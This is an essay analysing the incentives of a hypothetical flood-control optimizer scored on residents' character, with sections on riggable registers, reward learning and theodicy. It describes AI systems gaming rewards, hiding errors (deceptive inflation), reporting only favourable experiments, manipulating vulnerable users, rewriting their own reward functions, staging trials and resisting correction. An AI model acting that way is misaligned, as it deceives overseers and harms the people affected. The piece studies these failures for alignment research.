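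Ventura and Shute also proposed a version that would adjust during play to train persistence, but they didn't build it for this study. If a student struggled and gave up quickly, the game would offer easier problems, then harder ones once she spent more time on them. It might also encourage her. An optimizer designed only to measure persistence would be less likely to make the problems easier, and would keep making the game harder for the 84 good players until they struggled too.

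The 0.51 is only a correlation between two sets of computer puzzles. It does not show whether either set would identify the people who stay at the pumps.

### How much cheaper evidence helps

Suppose the town already records whether residents finish the training courses they start. A steadfast resident has a good record with probability 0.8, and anyone else with probability 0.35. A good record raises the optimizer's estimate of the probability that a resident is steadfast from 0.6 to 0.77, which is enough to assign her to the pumps, and a bad record lowers it to 0.32.

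A trial of someone with a good record is worth 1.51 points because it could still change the decision about them. One trial could no longer change the decision about someone with a bad record, so it is worth nothing. Since 62% of residents have good records, the average value of a trial falls from 2.22 to 0.94 points.

If each trial causes 1 point of suffering, the optimizer stops testing 38% of residents and keeps testing those with good records. A second independent record of the same quality would reduce the share it tests from 62% to 37%, all of them people whose two records disagree.

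The next table shows how good the evidence has to be. Each correlation is between the evidence and the trait itself. The figures assume that a resident's record and her conduct in a trial are independent once we know her character.

| Chance of a good record, if steadfast and if not | Correlation with the trait | Average value of a trial afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No record | – | 2.22 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.22 |
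| 0.68 and 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.86 |
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.94 |
| 0.84 and 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The weakest record doesn't reduce the incentive. Even a good result raises the estimate only to 0.64, below the 0.65 needed to put her on the pumps, so the record never settles the decision and a trial is worth as much as before. A designer therefore can't assume that adding harmless data will reduce the optimizer's incentive to seek floods, even slightly.

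Easily gathered evidence can lead the optimizer to put people through trials they would otherwise have escaped. Suppose its estimate that a resident has the trait is 0.3. Persevering in one trial would not get her the job, so the optimizer does not test her. Now suppose it can first check a record that is good with probability 0.8 if she has the trait and 0.35 if she doesn't. A good record would raise its estimate to 0.49, and persevering in a trial would then get her the job. Averaged over both possible records, the value of testing her rises from 0 to 0.56 points. An employer does much the same when he invites an applicant to a gruelling interview because her application was surprisingly strong.

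### Asking people what they would do

The council could also ask residents how they would behave in a flood. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, 2018) tested how well hypothetical answers predict real choices, using moral dilemmas in which harming one victim spares several others. Students first rated ten hypothetical dilemmas. A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and found two cages wired to an electroshock machine. After 20 seconds, the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other. No mouse actually received a shock.

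The students' ratings of the imaginary dilemmas didn't significantly predict whether they pressed the button. Neither did their scores for empathy, psychopathic traits or how central morality was to their sense of self. Another 83 students only read about the mice and said what they would do, and their ratings of the dilemmas did predict their answers. In this group, 34% refused to redirect the shock, compared with 16% of those who faced the cages.

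The ratings did predict how much the students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt. The study was too small to rule out a weak link between the ratings and behaviour. In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford object that the study was not the first comparison of its kind and that it replaced the human victims with mice.

A larger follow-up, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used human volunteers and mild but real shocks. Its 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a shock and shocking a third person instead. This time, participants' answers to imaginary dilemmas "moderately" predicted their real choices. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". Judging by the table above, a modest connection leaves most of the optimizer's incentive in place.

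The follow-up also raises a doubt about how much real trials reveal about character. After the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third changed their decision, mainly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn reports that the first choice did not predict the second. But in the running example, a resident who persevered once has a 0.79 chance of doing so again, and one who gave way has a 0.41 chance. If floods are more like Bostyn's experiment, the optimizer's figures of 0.9 and 0.3 are too far apart, and a flood is worth less than it calculates. The optimizer would then cause floods to get information they don't provide. The comparison is loose, because participants had watched the first shocks before choosing again, and because people disagree about which choice was virtuous, a disagreement that doesn't arise over staying at the pumps.

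The council could stage a trial, such as a flood drill or a hoax, but a more convincing trial is better evidence and also causes more of the distress that the council wanted to avoid. If residents know that a flood warning is a drill, it frightens nobody, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do in a flood. In the mouse experiment, which was a hoax, students rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and 59 gave the highest rating. Yet the average student thought it slightly more likely than not that there would be no shock. Virtual reality may be a reasonable compromise. Bostyn and colleagues note that it tends to shift people's choices in the same direction as the real dilemma did, though they could not say whether that was because it is more lifelike.

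### Simulating the residents

A *digital twin* is a language model that uses data about a particular person to predict how they would respond. If the optimizer had an accurate twin of every resident, it could simulate their responses to many floods without opening the sluice.

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for a council that already has records on people. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey that wasn't designed for the purpose, then tested them on 183 questions whose answers had been held back. The best twins reached 78.8% accuracy, measured by how close each answer was to the real one. The best correlation, which measures how well the twins reproduced who scored higher than whom, was 0.59. If twins could predict perseverance that well, the average value of a trial would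 fall to about half a point.

That condition is doubtful, because the held-back questions came from the same survey as the data. The survey covers subjects such as jobs, family and household equipment, where one answer often predicts another. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes. The average correlation was only 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only basic demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers.

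Several details suggest that virtue would be hard to measure with twins. Correlations were lower on questions where one answer was more socially desirable, and the twins seemed to lean towards that answer. Perseverance is socially desirable, so a twin may well predict that its original would stay at the pumps. The twins also varied less than the people did on 94% of outcomes. Estimates that are close together leave the optimizer uncertain about nearly everyone, and a trial is most valuable when the optimizer is uncertain.

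Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. In the town, the evidence about poorer residents could therefore be worse, which would strengthen the reason to put them through trials if their estimates stay near the borderline. Better data may help. When Park and colleagues gave a model both a two-hour interview and survey answers for each person, its accuracy varied less by income and education than when it had only demographic facts.

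A short profile of a person seems to add almost nothing to a language model's predictions of how they will respond. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled records of behavioural experiments with 208,021 participants and tested whether language models predicted individual responses better when given facts about the participant, such as age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores. The effect was close to zero in every model, and slightly negative in some. They also found that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant makes it worse at predicting people, and the council would probably be using an assistant.

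The results of Park and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in predicting how people act. With the interviews and surveys, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.8% of people's answers to the social survey, compared with 60.4% from demographic facts alone. Its estimates of their personality traits correlated at 0.86 with the scores from their own questionnaires. Participants also played five economic games for real money, with choices such as how much to share or whether to trust a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's predictions of these choices were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. A smaller model, which the researchers trained on other participants' choices in the games, reduced the error to 0.24, but it predicted nearly the same choice for everybody, so it doesn't help in deciding whom to put on the pumps.

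So the interviews and surveys greatly improved predictions of how people describe themselves, but not of what they did when they had to give something up. Staying at the pumps until four in the morning is more like the games than the questionnaire.

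## Trait estimates that the system can push upward

A linear trait score gives the optimizer no reason to test people, but only if the estimate is based on the right prior and a correct reading of the evidence. So far the estimate has been the optimizer's own. A cautious council might instead keep its own register of residents' characters and score the optimizer on the entries. But if the optimizer knows of faults in the register, it may be able to raise its score by exposing residents to hardship.

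Suppose the optimizer still believes, correctly, that 60% of residents are steadfast and that the pass rates in a real flood are 0.9 for them and 0.3 for the rest. The table shows how one trial changes a resident's entry under three faults, before subtracting any suffering.

| Register | Entry before | Expected entry after |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Enters untested residents at 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
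| Mistakes an easy staged trial for a flood | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Leaves out failures | 0.60 | 0.74 |

The last three registers are *riggable*, because the optimizer can change the expected entry through its choice of actions. They create a *direct-control incentive*, a reason to change something because doing so raises the score, regardless of what anyone learns.

### Low entries for untested people

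A council that doesn't want to give unearned credit might score every resident 0.3 until it has evidence about them. After a flood, it replaces the 0.3 with its honest estimate, which averages 0.6. So the optimizer gains 0.3 points per resident from a first flood, and it causes one whenever the suffering counts for less than that. If the council awards the points weekly, the gain over a year is about 15.6 points per resident.

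The register might instead use 0.3 as its prior and update it by Bayes' rule. One trial then raises the expected entry only to 0.39, and a second raises it to 0.46. The optimizer can still get the full gain of 0.3, but only by putting people through many trials.

Raising the starting entry to 0.6 removes the incentive on average, but not for every resident. Suppose the optimizer correctly estimates that 80% of people on one street and 40% on another are steadfast, while the register starts everyone at 0.6. A flood on the first street raises the expected entry there by about 0.08, and a flood on the second lowers it by the same amount. The optimizer would therefore flood the first street and protect the second. To remove the incentive completely, each entry has to match the optimizer's own estimate for that person.

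### Staged trials

The optimizer can also mislead the register about how hard a trial was. Suppose it lets a few inches of water into the street while pumps and volunteers wait around the corner. Steadfast residents cope with probability 0.98 and others with probability 0.85, but the register treats the result as if it came from a real flood. A resident now has a 0.928 chance of passing, so her expected entry is

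0.928 × 0.818 + 0.072 × 0.176 = 0.77.

If the staged flood causes 0.05 points of suffering, the optimizer gains about 0.12 points, and it can then stage more floods. Two staged floods raise the expected entry to about 0.85, and after enough of them the register will list everyone in town as almost certainly steadfast. This eventually happens with any staged trial that people without the trait pass more than about 64% of the time.

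A staged flood does less harm than a real one, but the false entries can still lead the council to assign residents to the wrong job. A resident who passes has an entry of 0.818, so the council expects her to add 6.36 points on the pumps. The real probability that she is steadfast is only 0.634, so her expected contribution there is 2.7 points, less than the 3 she would add in the office.

Earlier, the optimizer could certify at most 75% of residents by designing a test, because the evaluator knew the design. That limit no longer holds if the evaluator is wrong about the design.

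### Records that leave out failures

Suppose the optimizer reports trial results and can omit some. If a resident perseveres, her entry rises to 0.818. If she gives up, the optimizer reports nothing and the entry stays at 0.6. So one trial raises the expected entry to 0.744. If trials are mild enough, the optimizer keeps testing each resident until she succeeds, as it did when only her first act counted, so everyone ends up at 0.818.

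The council could correct for this if it knew how many attempts each success might have taken. If the optimizer was allowed only one attempt, the right entry after a success is 0.82. If it was allowed up to three, the right entry is 0.70. With up to ten it is 0.61, so the council learns almost nothing from the success.

Companies that test AI models face the same temptation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) studies Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. The site let a few preferred companies test several versions privately and publish only the final one. In the paper's simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. In its experiments on the real site, submitting several versions could help even when they were identical. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that outsiders can't apply a fixed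 correction because they can't see how many versions a company tried.

AI systems also select favourable results for themselves. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out research and write papers about it. Both systems chose which experiments to report by using a reward that favoured strong test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. But they didn't favour benchmarks on which their own methods did well. An automated auditor that read only the finished papers detected flaws with 51% accuracy, about as well as guessing. Its accuracy was 74% when it also had the logs and code. The council would similarly need a record of every trial, including the ones that went badly.

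### When a system's actions affect what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues worked out the general theory in 2020, for systems that learn their own goals while pursuing them. Their systems learn a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a score to each possible history of actions and observations. A learning process says how probable each reward function *R* is after a complete history *h*. The average of the reward functions, weighted by those probabilities, is

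e(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*) *R*.

The process is *unriggable* if the expected value of e(*h*) is the same whatever policy the system follows, starting from any point. Otherwise it is riggable. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on which world μ the system is in, so that the history merely helps identify the world:

P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | μ) P(μ | *h*).

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be influenced.

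The paper's example is a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and accepts the answer. Being a banker is worth 10 points to a child who should be a banker, and being a doctor is worth 1 point to a child who should be a doctor. What kind of process this is depends on what the parents would say:

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals which career is right.
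- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable. Both parents offer the same odds, but when they disagree the child's choice of parent settles the career.
- If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses a career by choosing whom to ask.

In the riggable case, suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by one point under either reward function. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 point from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, since it leaves the child worse off under the reward functions for both careers. They prove that a system maximizing an unriggable objective never does this.

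An unriggable process can still be manipulated, as another of their examples shows. A coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is supposed to win with that colour. Before the toss, the program can arrange to be rewarded if the other colour wins instead. The probability of being rewarded for a white win is one half whether or not it does this, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

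### The gridworld experiments

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simple agents in a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. Money lies in one square and a stethoscope in another, and each move lowers the agent's score by 0.1 points. Entering a parent's square counts as asking that parent. If the agent has asked nobody, the banker's reward function and the doctor's each count for half of its score.

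The experiment compares this standard agent with a "counterfactual" agent, whose reward function is the one it would have learned by walking straight to the mother. The experiment also treats the mother's answer as correct when calculating each agent's true reward.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own score | What it really earns | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
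| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, but unknown which | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent already knows what the mother will say, but it has to "go and check" because only an answer it has received counts. It loses 0.4 points by making the detour. In the second, it knows that asking would make it a doctor, so it avoids asking and keeps half of the banker's reward. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, and it pursues the wrong career when the parents disagree.

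The experiments illustrate the theory but can't show how often real systems behave this way. The comparison also favours the counterfactual agent, since its designers built it to follow the mother and then graded both agents by her answer.

### How far the parallel goes

In the town, the nearest equivalent of "go and check" is an objective that credits only demonstrated virtue, such as the earlier score for each resident's first act of perseverance. Suppose that act earns one point and only recorded trials count. One resident has nursed her dying mother for three years, and the optimizer is certain that she would also persevere in a flood. A flood wouldn't change an honest estimate of her perseverance or affect any job assignment. But it would raise the council's score by one point, so the optimizer has a reason to flood her shop.

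This gives a way to tell the two incentives apart. If the optimizer would still cause a trial whose result it could predict perfectly, it can't be doing so to gain information.

The parallel is limited because the gridworld agent is learning what its own goal should be, while the town's optimizer has a fixed goal that includes an estimate of other people's characters. The agent also bears the burden of its own detour, whereas the resident does most of the suffering in the town.

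The agent that asks nobody resembles an optimizer whose register gives people initial estimates that are too high. Suppose a resident's entry is 0.6, but the optimizer knows she gives up on most things. It will keep her away from even harmless evidence, as it would if the pass mark were low.

Removing the incentive for hardship doesn't guarantee an accurate register, as the agent that asks the father shows. Suppose the council accepts a certificate from either of two assessors, one who watches people in floods and one who watches them at the gym. If each passes 60% of residents, and the optimizer can't predict who will pass, its choice of assessor doesn't change the average entry. It will choose the gym assessor because that causes less suffering. This avoids flooding anyone, but the council may then choose its pump crews by who exercises regularly.

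### Learned rewards since 2020

Systems that influence their own reward functions are now a practical concern. Developers commonly train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their preferences, and the first is trained to score well on those predictions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* notes that the two models form a feedback loop if developers keep retraining the reward model on new answers from the language model.

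*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) updates the reward model at fixed intervals, such as every few hundred training steps. A stronger model grades new answers, the reward model learns from the grades, and training continues. *RLAnything* (2026) updates the reward model too, and uses its evaluations to adapt the tasks.

Such a loop makes rigging possible, but it isn't evidence that rigging happens. Retraining can also correct mistakes. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) argues that a model seeking high scores tends to produce answers that expose the reward model's weaknesses, and uses those answers to improve the reward model.

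*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is the closest later work to the faulty registers. It studies what happens when the people giving feedback see only part of what an AI system does. In one example, an assistant installs software and the user sees only a log. If the user is too trusting, the assistant learns to hide error messages, so a failed installation looks better than it is. If the user is too suspicious of a silent log, the assistant learns to print long reports that the user would rather not read.

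Lang and colleagues call the first behaviour "deceptive inflation" and the second "overjustification". Staged trials are a form of inflation. Testing people to raise a low starting entry is closer to overjustification, because the optimizer sacrifices something of real value to correct an underestimate. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, a system hides bad luck and gives up something of value to reveal good luck, much like the optimizer that reports only successes. They also prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that if standard training produces a policy worse than the best available one, the worse policy must show inflation, overjustification or both.

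The researchers then modelled what the person believes after seeing the log. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used this model found it in three. In the fourth, the feedback didn't contain enough information to determine what the person wanted. So it may help to give the register information about how staged trials work, but some faults would remain even if it modelled the evidence perfectly.

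Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate vulnerable users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved appropriately with the rest. Such manipulation could easily be hidden in an average over all users. Likewise, if a few of the council's clerks were easy to fool, an optimizer might stage trials only for them.

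Developers have also trained reward models on reactions from real users. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier system, RLUF, whose reward model predicts whether a user will react positively. RLUF improved results in live use but also created pressure towards reward hacking.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on an older set of nine gridworlds, which doesn't include the career gridworld. In one, an agent has to water tomatoes but can also make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 points on the reward it could observe and 3.41 on the hidden measure of what the designers wanted. One of the four models tested showed no gap. The prompts didn't explain the goal, so some failures may reflect confusion, but training smaller models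 directly on the observed reward generally widened the gap.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of reward hacking and calls the evidence consistent but weak. In one, language models trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions without being trained to, though in less than 1% of attempts and under artificial training conditions. Together, these results make it plausible that an optimizer would learn to exploit a faulty register, but they don't show how likely that is.

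### Scoring by what would have been learned anyway

The counterfactual agent uses a fix that Armstrong and colleagues say can make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, if we tell a system to maximize the reward described in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the description itself. If we instead tell it to maximize the reward that would have been in the envelope had we never switched it on, it gains nothing by writing a new description.

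More formally, the designer picks a fixed default policy π and asks what the learning process would have concluded if the system had followed it:

P(*R* | μ) = Σ P(*h* | π, μ) P(*R* | *h*).

Suppose the town's default is to maintain the flood bank on last year's schedule and hold one voluntary drill in spring. The optimizer then has to use the entries the register would have contained under that default. A flood from the sluice, a staged trial or a missing report doesn't change those entries, so the incentives for all three disappear.

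The repair removes the incentive but does not correct the error. If nobody would have tested a resident under the default, her entry stays at 0.3, even though the correct figure is 0.6.

It also can't be applied directly to a score that consists of the entries themselves. In the gridworld, the default determines which career counts, but the agent still has to walk to the money. In the town, fixing the entries would fix the whole score, so nothing the optimizer did could change it, even helping someone become more persevering. The council would have to use the fixed entries for something else, such as deciding which job assignments earn points.

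Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, find a similar problem with people's preferences. One of the eight objectives they compare judges an AI system by the preferences people would have had if it had done nothing. This objective gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and it can still encourage unwanted influence. For example, if a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, the system may push him into it because he would have kept wanting it had the system done nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious, often recommending that the system do nothing.

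The default also has to be chosen and modelled. If the gridworld's default had been to visit the father, his word would have counted as correct. In the town, someone has to decide whether last year's maintenance schedule was good enough, and the optimizer has to predict how the river and the residents would have behaved under it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) says that such predictions can take a lot of computing and depend on causes that work the same way in the real and imagined cases.

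The optimizer may also still have an incentive to gather information. If it doesn't know how a resident would have done in the spring drill, it could test her now to find out. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives a more alarming example, in which a system forcefully interrogates its user to learn what they want. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), an assistant may interfere with what a person can see in order to learn her preferences from what she does. Letting her tell the assistant her preferences removes that incentive. But residents can't report their own perseverance as reliably as they can report their preferences.

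The repair's most serious drawback is that it makes the system harder to correct. Suppose the optimizer refuses a resident a grant, she complains, and the council investigates and discovers that 0.3 is too low. Under the default, nobody would have refused her, so there would have been no complaint and no correction, and the optimizer would therefore go on using 0.3. If the council's corrections do count, the optimizer has a reason to influence them, for example by scheduling the annual review just after a successful staged flood. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers of an unriggable one have to get a great deal right in advance.

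To keep correction possible, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests a system that plans as if nobody will change its learning process. Such a system has no reason to prevent a change or bring one about, but it also has no reason to protect the process from accidental changes.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives the system two versions of each action, one that accepts updates to its goal and one that rejects them without giving anything up. The system values both as if it had rejected the update, then adds a small bonus for accepting. It therefore accepts, and has no reason to sacrifice anything to prevent an update. For the town, this would mean choosing repairs as if the council would never amend the register, while leaving the council free to amend it. The council would have to build into the optimizer a way to refuse updates without losing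 anything, then rely on the optimizer never to use it.

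## When hardship itself changes the trait

Repairing the register removes the incentive to inflate its entries, but a trait score also rises when residents actually become more steadfast. If hardship strengthens character, the optimizer has an incentive to cause hardship even when every estimate is unbiased and no later decision depends on the results.

The running example has so far assumed that a trial reveals the trait without altering it. Suppose instead that a trial makes a person without the trait steadfast with probability *g* (for growth) and breaks a steadfast person with probability *d* (for damage). The probability that an average resident is steadfast then changes by

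0.4*g* − 0.6*d*.

If *g* is 0.1 and *d* is 0.05, the change is 0.04 − 0.03 = +0.01. An honest estimate rises by 0.01 on average too. (The earlier result that honest estimates gain nothing on average applied only to floods that leave people's characters alone.)

Suppose the town can also offer a course in which residents practise finishing difficult projects. The course makes people without the trait steadfast with probability 0.08 and takes the trait from nobody, so it raises the steadfast share of residents by 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.032. The flood is slightly better at strengthening people who lack the trait, but the course adds about three times as much overall because it doesn't harm the steadfast majority.

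| Probability that she is steadfast | Change from a flood | Change from the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.070 | +0.064 |
| 0.6 | +0.010 | +0.032 |
| 0.9 | −0.035 | +0.008 |

If suffering is ignored, a flood strengthens the trait more than the course does for anyone whose estimate is below about 0.29. The optimizer would therefore direct hardship at the residents with the lowest estimates, whereas when it was maximizing a count of acts, it targeted people who had already persevered.

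Even a little suffering outweighs a single gain of 0.01. But growth can last, and if the council awards the score every week, a lasting gain of 0.01 adds up to 1 point after 100 weeks, enough to offset a flood that causes 1 point of suffering.

Repeating the floods achieves little, because each one breaks some of the people whom earlier floods strengthened. With these figures, floods alone can never raise the share of steadfast residents above two thirds. If each course works as well as the one before, three would bring the share to 69%, at which point another flood would lower it, and ten would bring it to about 83%. So a good substitute can fairly quickly remove the incentive to put the average resident through another flood, though someone who starts at 0.2 would need eleven courses.

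### The case that character needs real adversity

All this depends on *g* and *d*, and some philosophers of religion think that hardship is indispensable to good character. John Hick's *The Problem of Evil* (1963) develops an idea from Irenaeus, an early Church Father, who taught that God made human beings as persons in his image but that they must still grow freely into his likeness. Hick calls the world a place of "soul-making". On this view, people who complain that a loving God would have made life more comfortable are thinking of the world as a cage built for a pet.

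Hick argues for this by imagining a world where no one can come to harm. A murderer's knife turns to paper, a robbed bank fills up with money again, and a climber who falls floats to the ground. Nobody needs to work, since idleness does no damage, and there is no science, because the laws of nature keep changing to protect people. Courage would have no point, and people couldn't form the idea of generosity. Hick concludes that this world might be very pleasant but would be "the worst of all possible worlds" for developing character.

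Hick's argument is persuasive about a world without any difficulty, but much less so about adding a flood to a town that already has many difficulties. Hick says that if our world lacked its particular trials, it would have to contain others instead. Residents beside a tamed river would still face illnesses, bereavements, failing businesses and difficult teenagers. His argument gives the council a reason not to let an optimizer remove every obstacle from people's lives, but it doesn't justify letting the optimizer open the sluice.

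### Hardship as an opportunity

In his 2007 lecture *The Problem of Evil*, Richard Swinburne, another philosopher of religion, argues that some good choices are logically possible only in response to something bad. Nobody can bear suffering courageously, for example, without suffering. This claim is easy to confuse with soul-making, but it would be true even if *g* were zero and hardship never improved anyone.

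In *Providence and the Problem of Evil*, Swinburne gives courage a "dual role": it is good to show courage, and people who show it when it is difficult make themselves naturally courageous. A designer who accepts the first point has a reason to credit acts, and the second is a reason to credit traits if hardship does have the effect Swinburne describes.

A course could replace a flood as a way of building character, but it can't give anyone the chance to bear a flood well. The possibility of such a substitute is therefore a stronger objection to Hick than to Swinburne. But Swinburne himself says it would be "crazy" for God to multiply pains in order to multiply compassion, and he accepts that beyond some point the harm of more pain outweighs the good of the opportunities it brings.

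Swinburne also has a demanding test for when someone may let another person suffer. In his lecture, a parent may take a child to the dentist because there is no other way to get the benefit, the benefit does follow, it is worth the risk, and the parent has the right to decide. A stranger may not take the child without the parents' permission, even if the child's teeth would be better for it. Swinburne thinks the right to decide belongs to those who have given a person much of what is good in their life, and that God has it to a far greater degree than parents.

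The town's optimizer fails this test because, if a course builds the trait, a flood isn't the only way to get the benefit. The optimizer is also much more like the stranger than the parent. Even a designer who accepts Swinburne's whole defence of God can't use it to justify a machine that floods shops.

He mentions the campaigns for better flood defences after Hurricane Katrina as one of the good responses that disasters make possible. In the town, an optimizer in charge of the flood bank can improve the defences without a disaster.

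### Excess, and people whom hardship crushes

People who accept that character needs some adversity can still object to the amount. Earp (2024), in *God and the Problem of Evil*, compares three playrooms a parent might prepare for two children. The first has padded surfaces, endless ice cream and a television. The second is an ordinary room with toys, such as a ball and a bat, that the children could use to hurt each other. In the third, the parent occasionally poisons their food. Earp agrees with Hick that the padded room would be bad for the children's moral development, but thinks the ordinary room would be enough to support it.

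An optimizer can also choose among many levels of difficulty, so the soul-making argument supports causing a flood only if milder difficulties wouldn't produce the same growth.

Earp also objects that some people endure one disaster after another while others suffer almost nothing, and that some suffering is "soul-crushing". Hick had already conceded much of this, writing that calamities sometimes produce patience and steadfastness but sometimes lead to resentment, fear and the disintegration of character. He concludes that soul-making must continue after death if it is to have more than partial success, and that a future good must justify what people went through on the way. The council can't promise its residents an afterlife, so it has to count the damage that hardship does to their character as a loss.

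According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theodicies*, Hick replies to such cases that a harsh world offers opportunities for growth rather than guarantees. On his view, people who become bitter have responded badly to an opportunity, and God isn't to blame. The entry points out that this can't be right about infants who die, or about people whose trauma leaves them psychologically unable to respond well. Blame is irrelevant to the optimizer's calculation, because the trait score falls when a steadfast resident gives up on everything, even if it wasn't her fault.

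Swinburne further replies that people who suffer also benefit by being of use to others, for example by giving their neighbours a chance to become compassionate. According to the encyclopedia, Ekstrom objects that using people this way without their consent violates their dignity. Some philosophers accept a *victim-centred constraint*, under which a person's suffering must be justified by a good for that same person.

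An ordinary trait score doesn't require that the people who suffer be the ones who improve. If it adds up compassion across the town, and watching one street flood makes people on the other streets more compassionate, the optimizer could flood the same street repeatedly. Giving credit only for growth in the people who suffer would prevent this, but the optimizer could still cause people hardship to improve them.

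### Traits without the struggle

Another objection to soul-making is that God could have created people who were good from the start. Hick thinks such people would not be free in relation to God. He compares them to a patient acting out a hypnotist's suggestions. The patient seems free, even to himself, but the hypnotist has determined what he will do. Hick also holds that good character is more valuable when acquired through struggle than when given ready-made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a tension here, since God's own virtues are not acquired.

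This disagreement matters for an optimizer that can instil traits without hardship, such as through persuasion, a drug or a very effective course. If ready-made traits are just as good, the optimizer can supply them and the soul-making argument for hardship fails. If Hick is right, a score that measures only a trait's strength leaves out part of what matters, and the optimizer may turn residents into something like the hypnotist's patient.

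If a designer who agreed with Hick credited only character that people had acquired through adversity, the original problem would return, because no trait could score without a trial. This rule would also fit badly with Hick's reasoning. He objects to one agent fixing another's choices, and an optimizer that designed a flood to make nearly everyone steadfast would come close to doing that. His argument would support the optimizer's hardships less the more reliably they produced the trait.

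Practice seems a better answer. Swinburne quotes Aristotle's remark that we become brave by doing brave acts, and a resident on a voluntary course still develops the trait through her own work rather than being given it. People may need to face some danger to learn how to face it, but on a climbing wall, unlike in a flood, they can choose when to start and stop.

### What people report after adversity

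Soul-making is a causal claim, so evidence can bear on it in a way that it can't on Moore's arguments about the value of compassion. Seery, Holman and Silver's *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010) is probably the study people most often have in mind. It surveyed 2,398 US adults about which of 37 kinds of bad event they had experienced, from bereavement and assault to floods, and how many times. It then tracked their distress, life satisfaction, symptoms of post-traumatic stress, and *functional impairment*, which is how far their health interfered with work and social life.

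Overall, people with more adversity did worse on all four measures. For each additional standard deviation of adversity, distress was 0.17 standard deviations higher and life satisfaction 0.06 lower. But a curve fitted the data better than a straight line. People who had experienced a few bad events were doing better than both those who had experienced many and the 8.1% who reported none.

| Outcome | Slope at no adversity | Slope at high adversity |
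|---|---|---|
| Distress | −0.23 | +0.45 |
| Functional impairment | −0.36 | +0.48 |
| Post-traumatic stress symptoms | −0.35 | +0.40 |
| Life satisfaction | +0.34 | −0.33 |

Each figure is the slope of the curve at one point, in standard deviations of the outcome per standard deviation of adversity. "High" means one standard deviation above average. The researchers compressed the adversity scale and most of the outcomes to reduce the influence of extreme scores. Without the compression, the initial improvement in distress was no longer statistically significant, but the other three improvements remained significant.

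Seery and colleagues also found that people with some earlier adversity were the least affected by recent bad events. This finding is closer to what a council would want to know, because it concerns how people cope when something new goes wrong.

People with two to four events tended to report the best outcomes, but the median person had already had seven. Even if the curve described cause and effect, one more disaster would make a typical adult worse off. An optimizer therefore couldn't use these results to justify causing a moderate flood.

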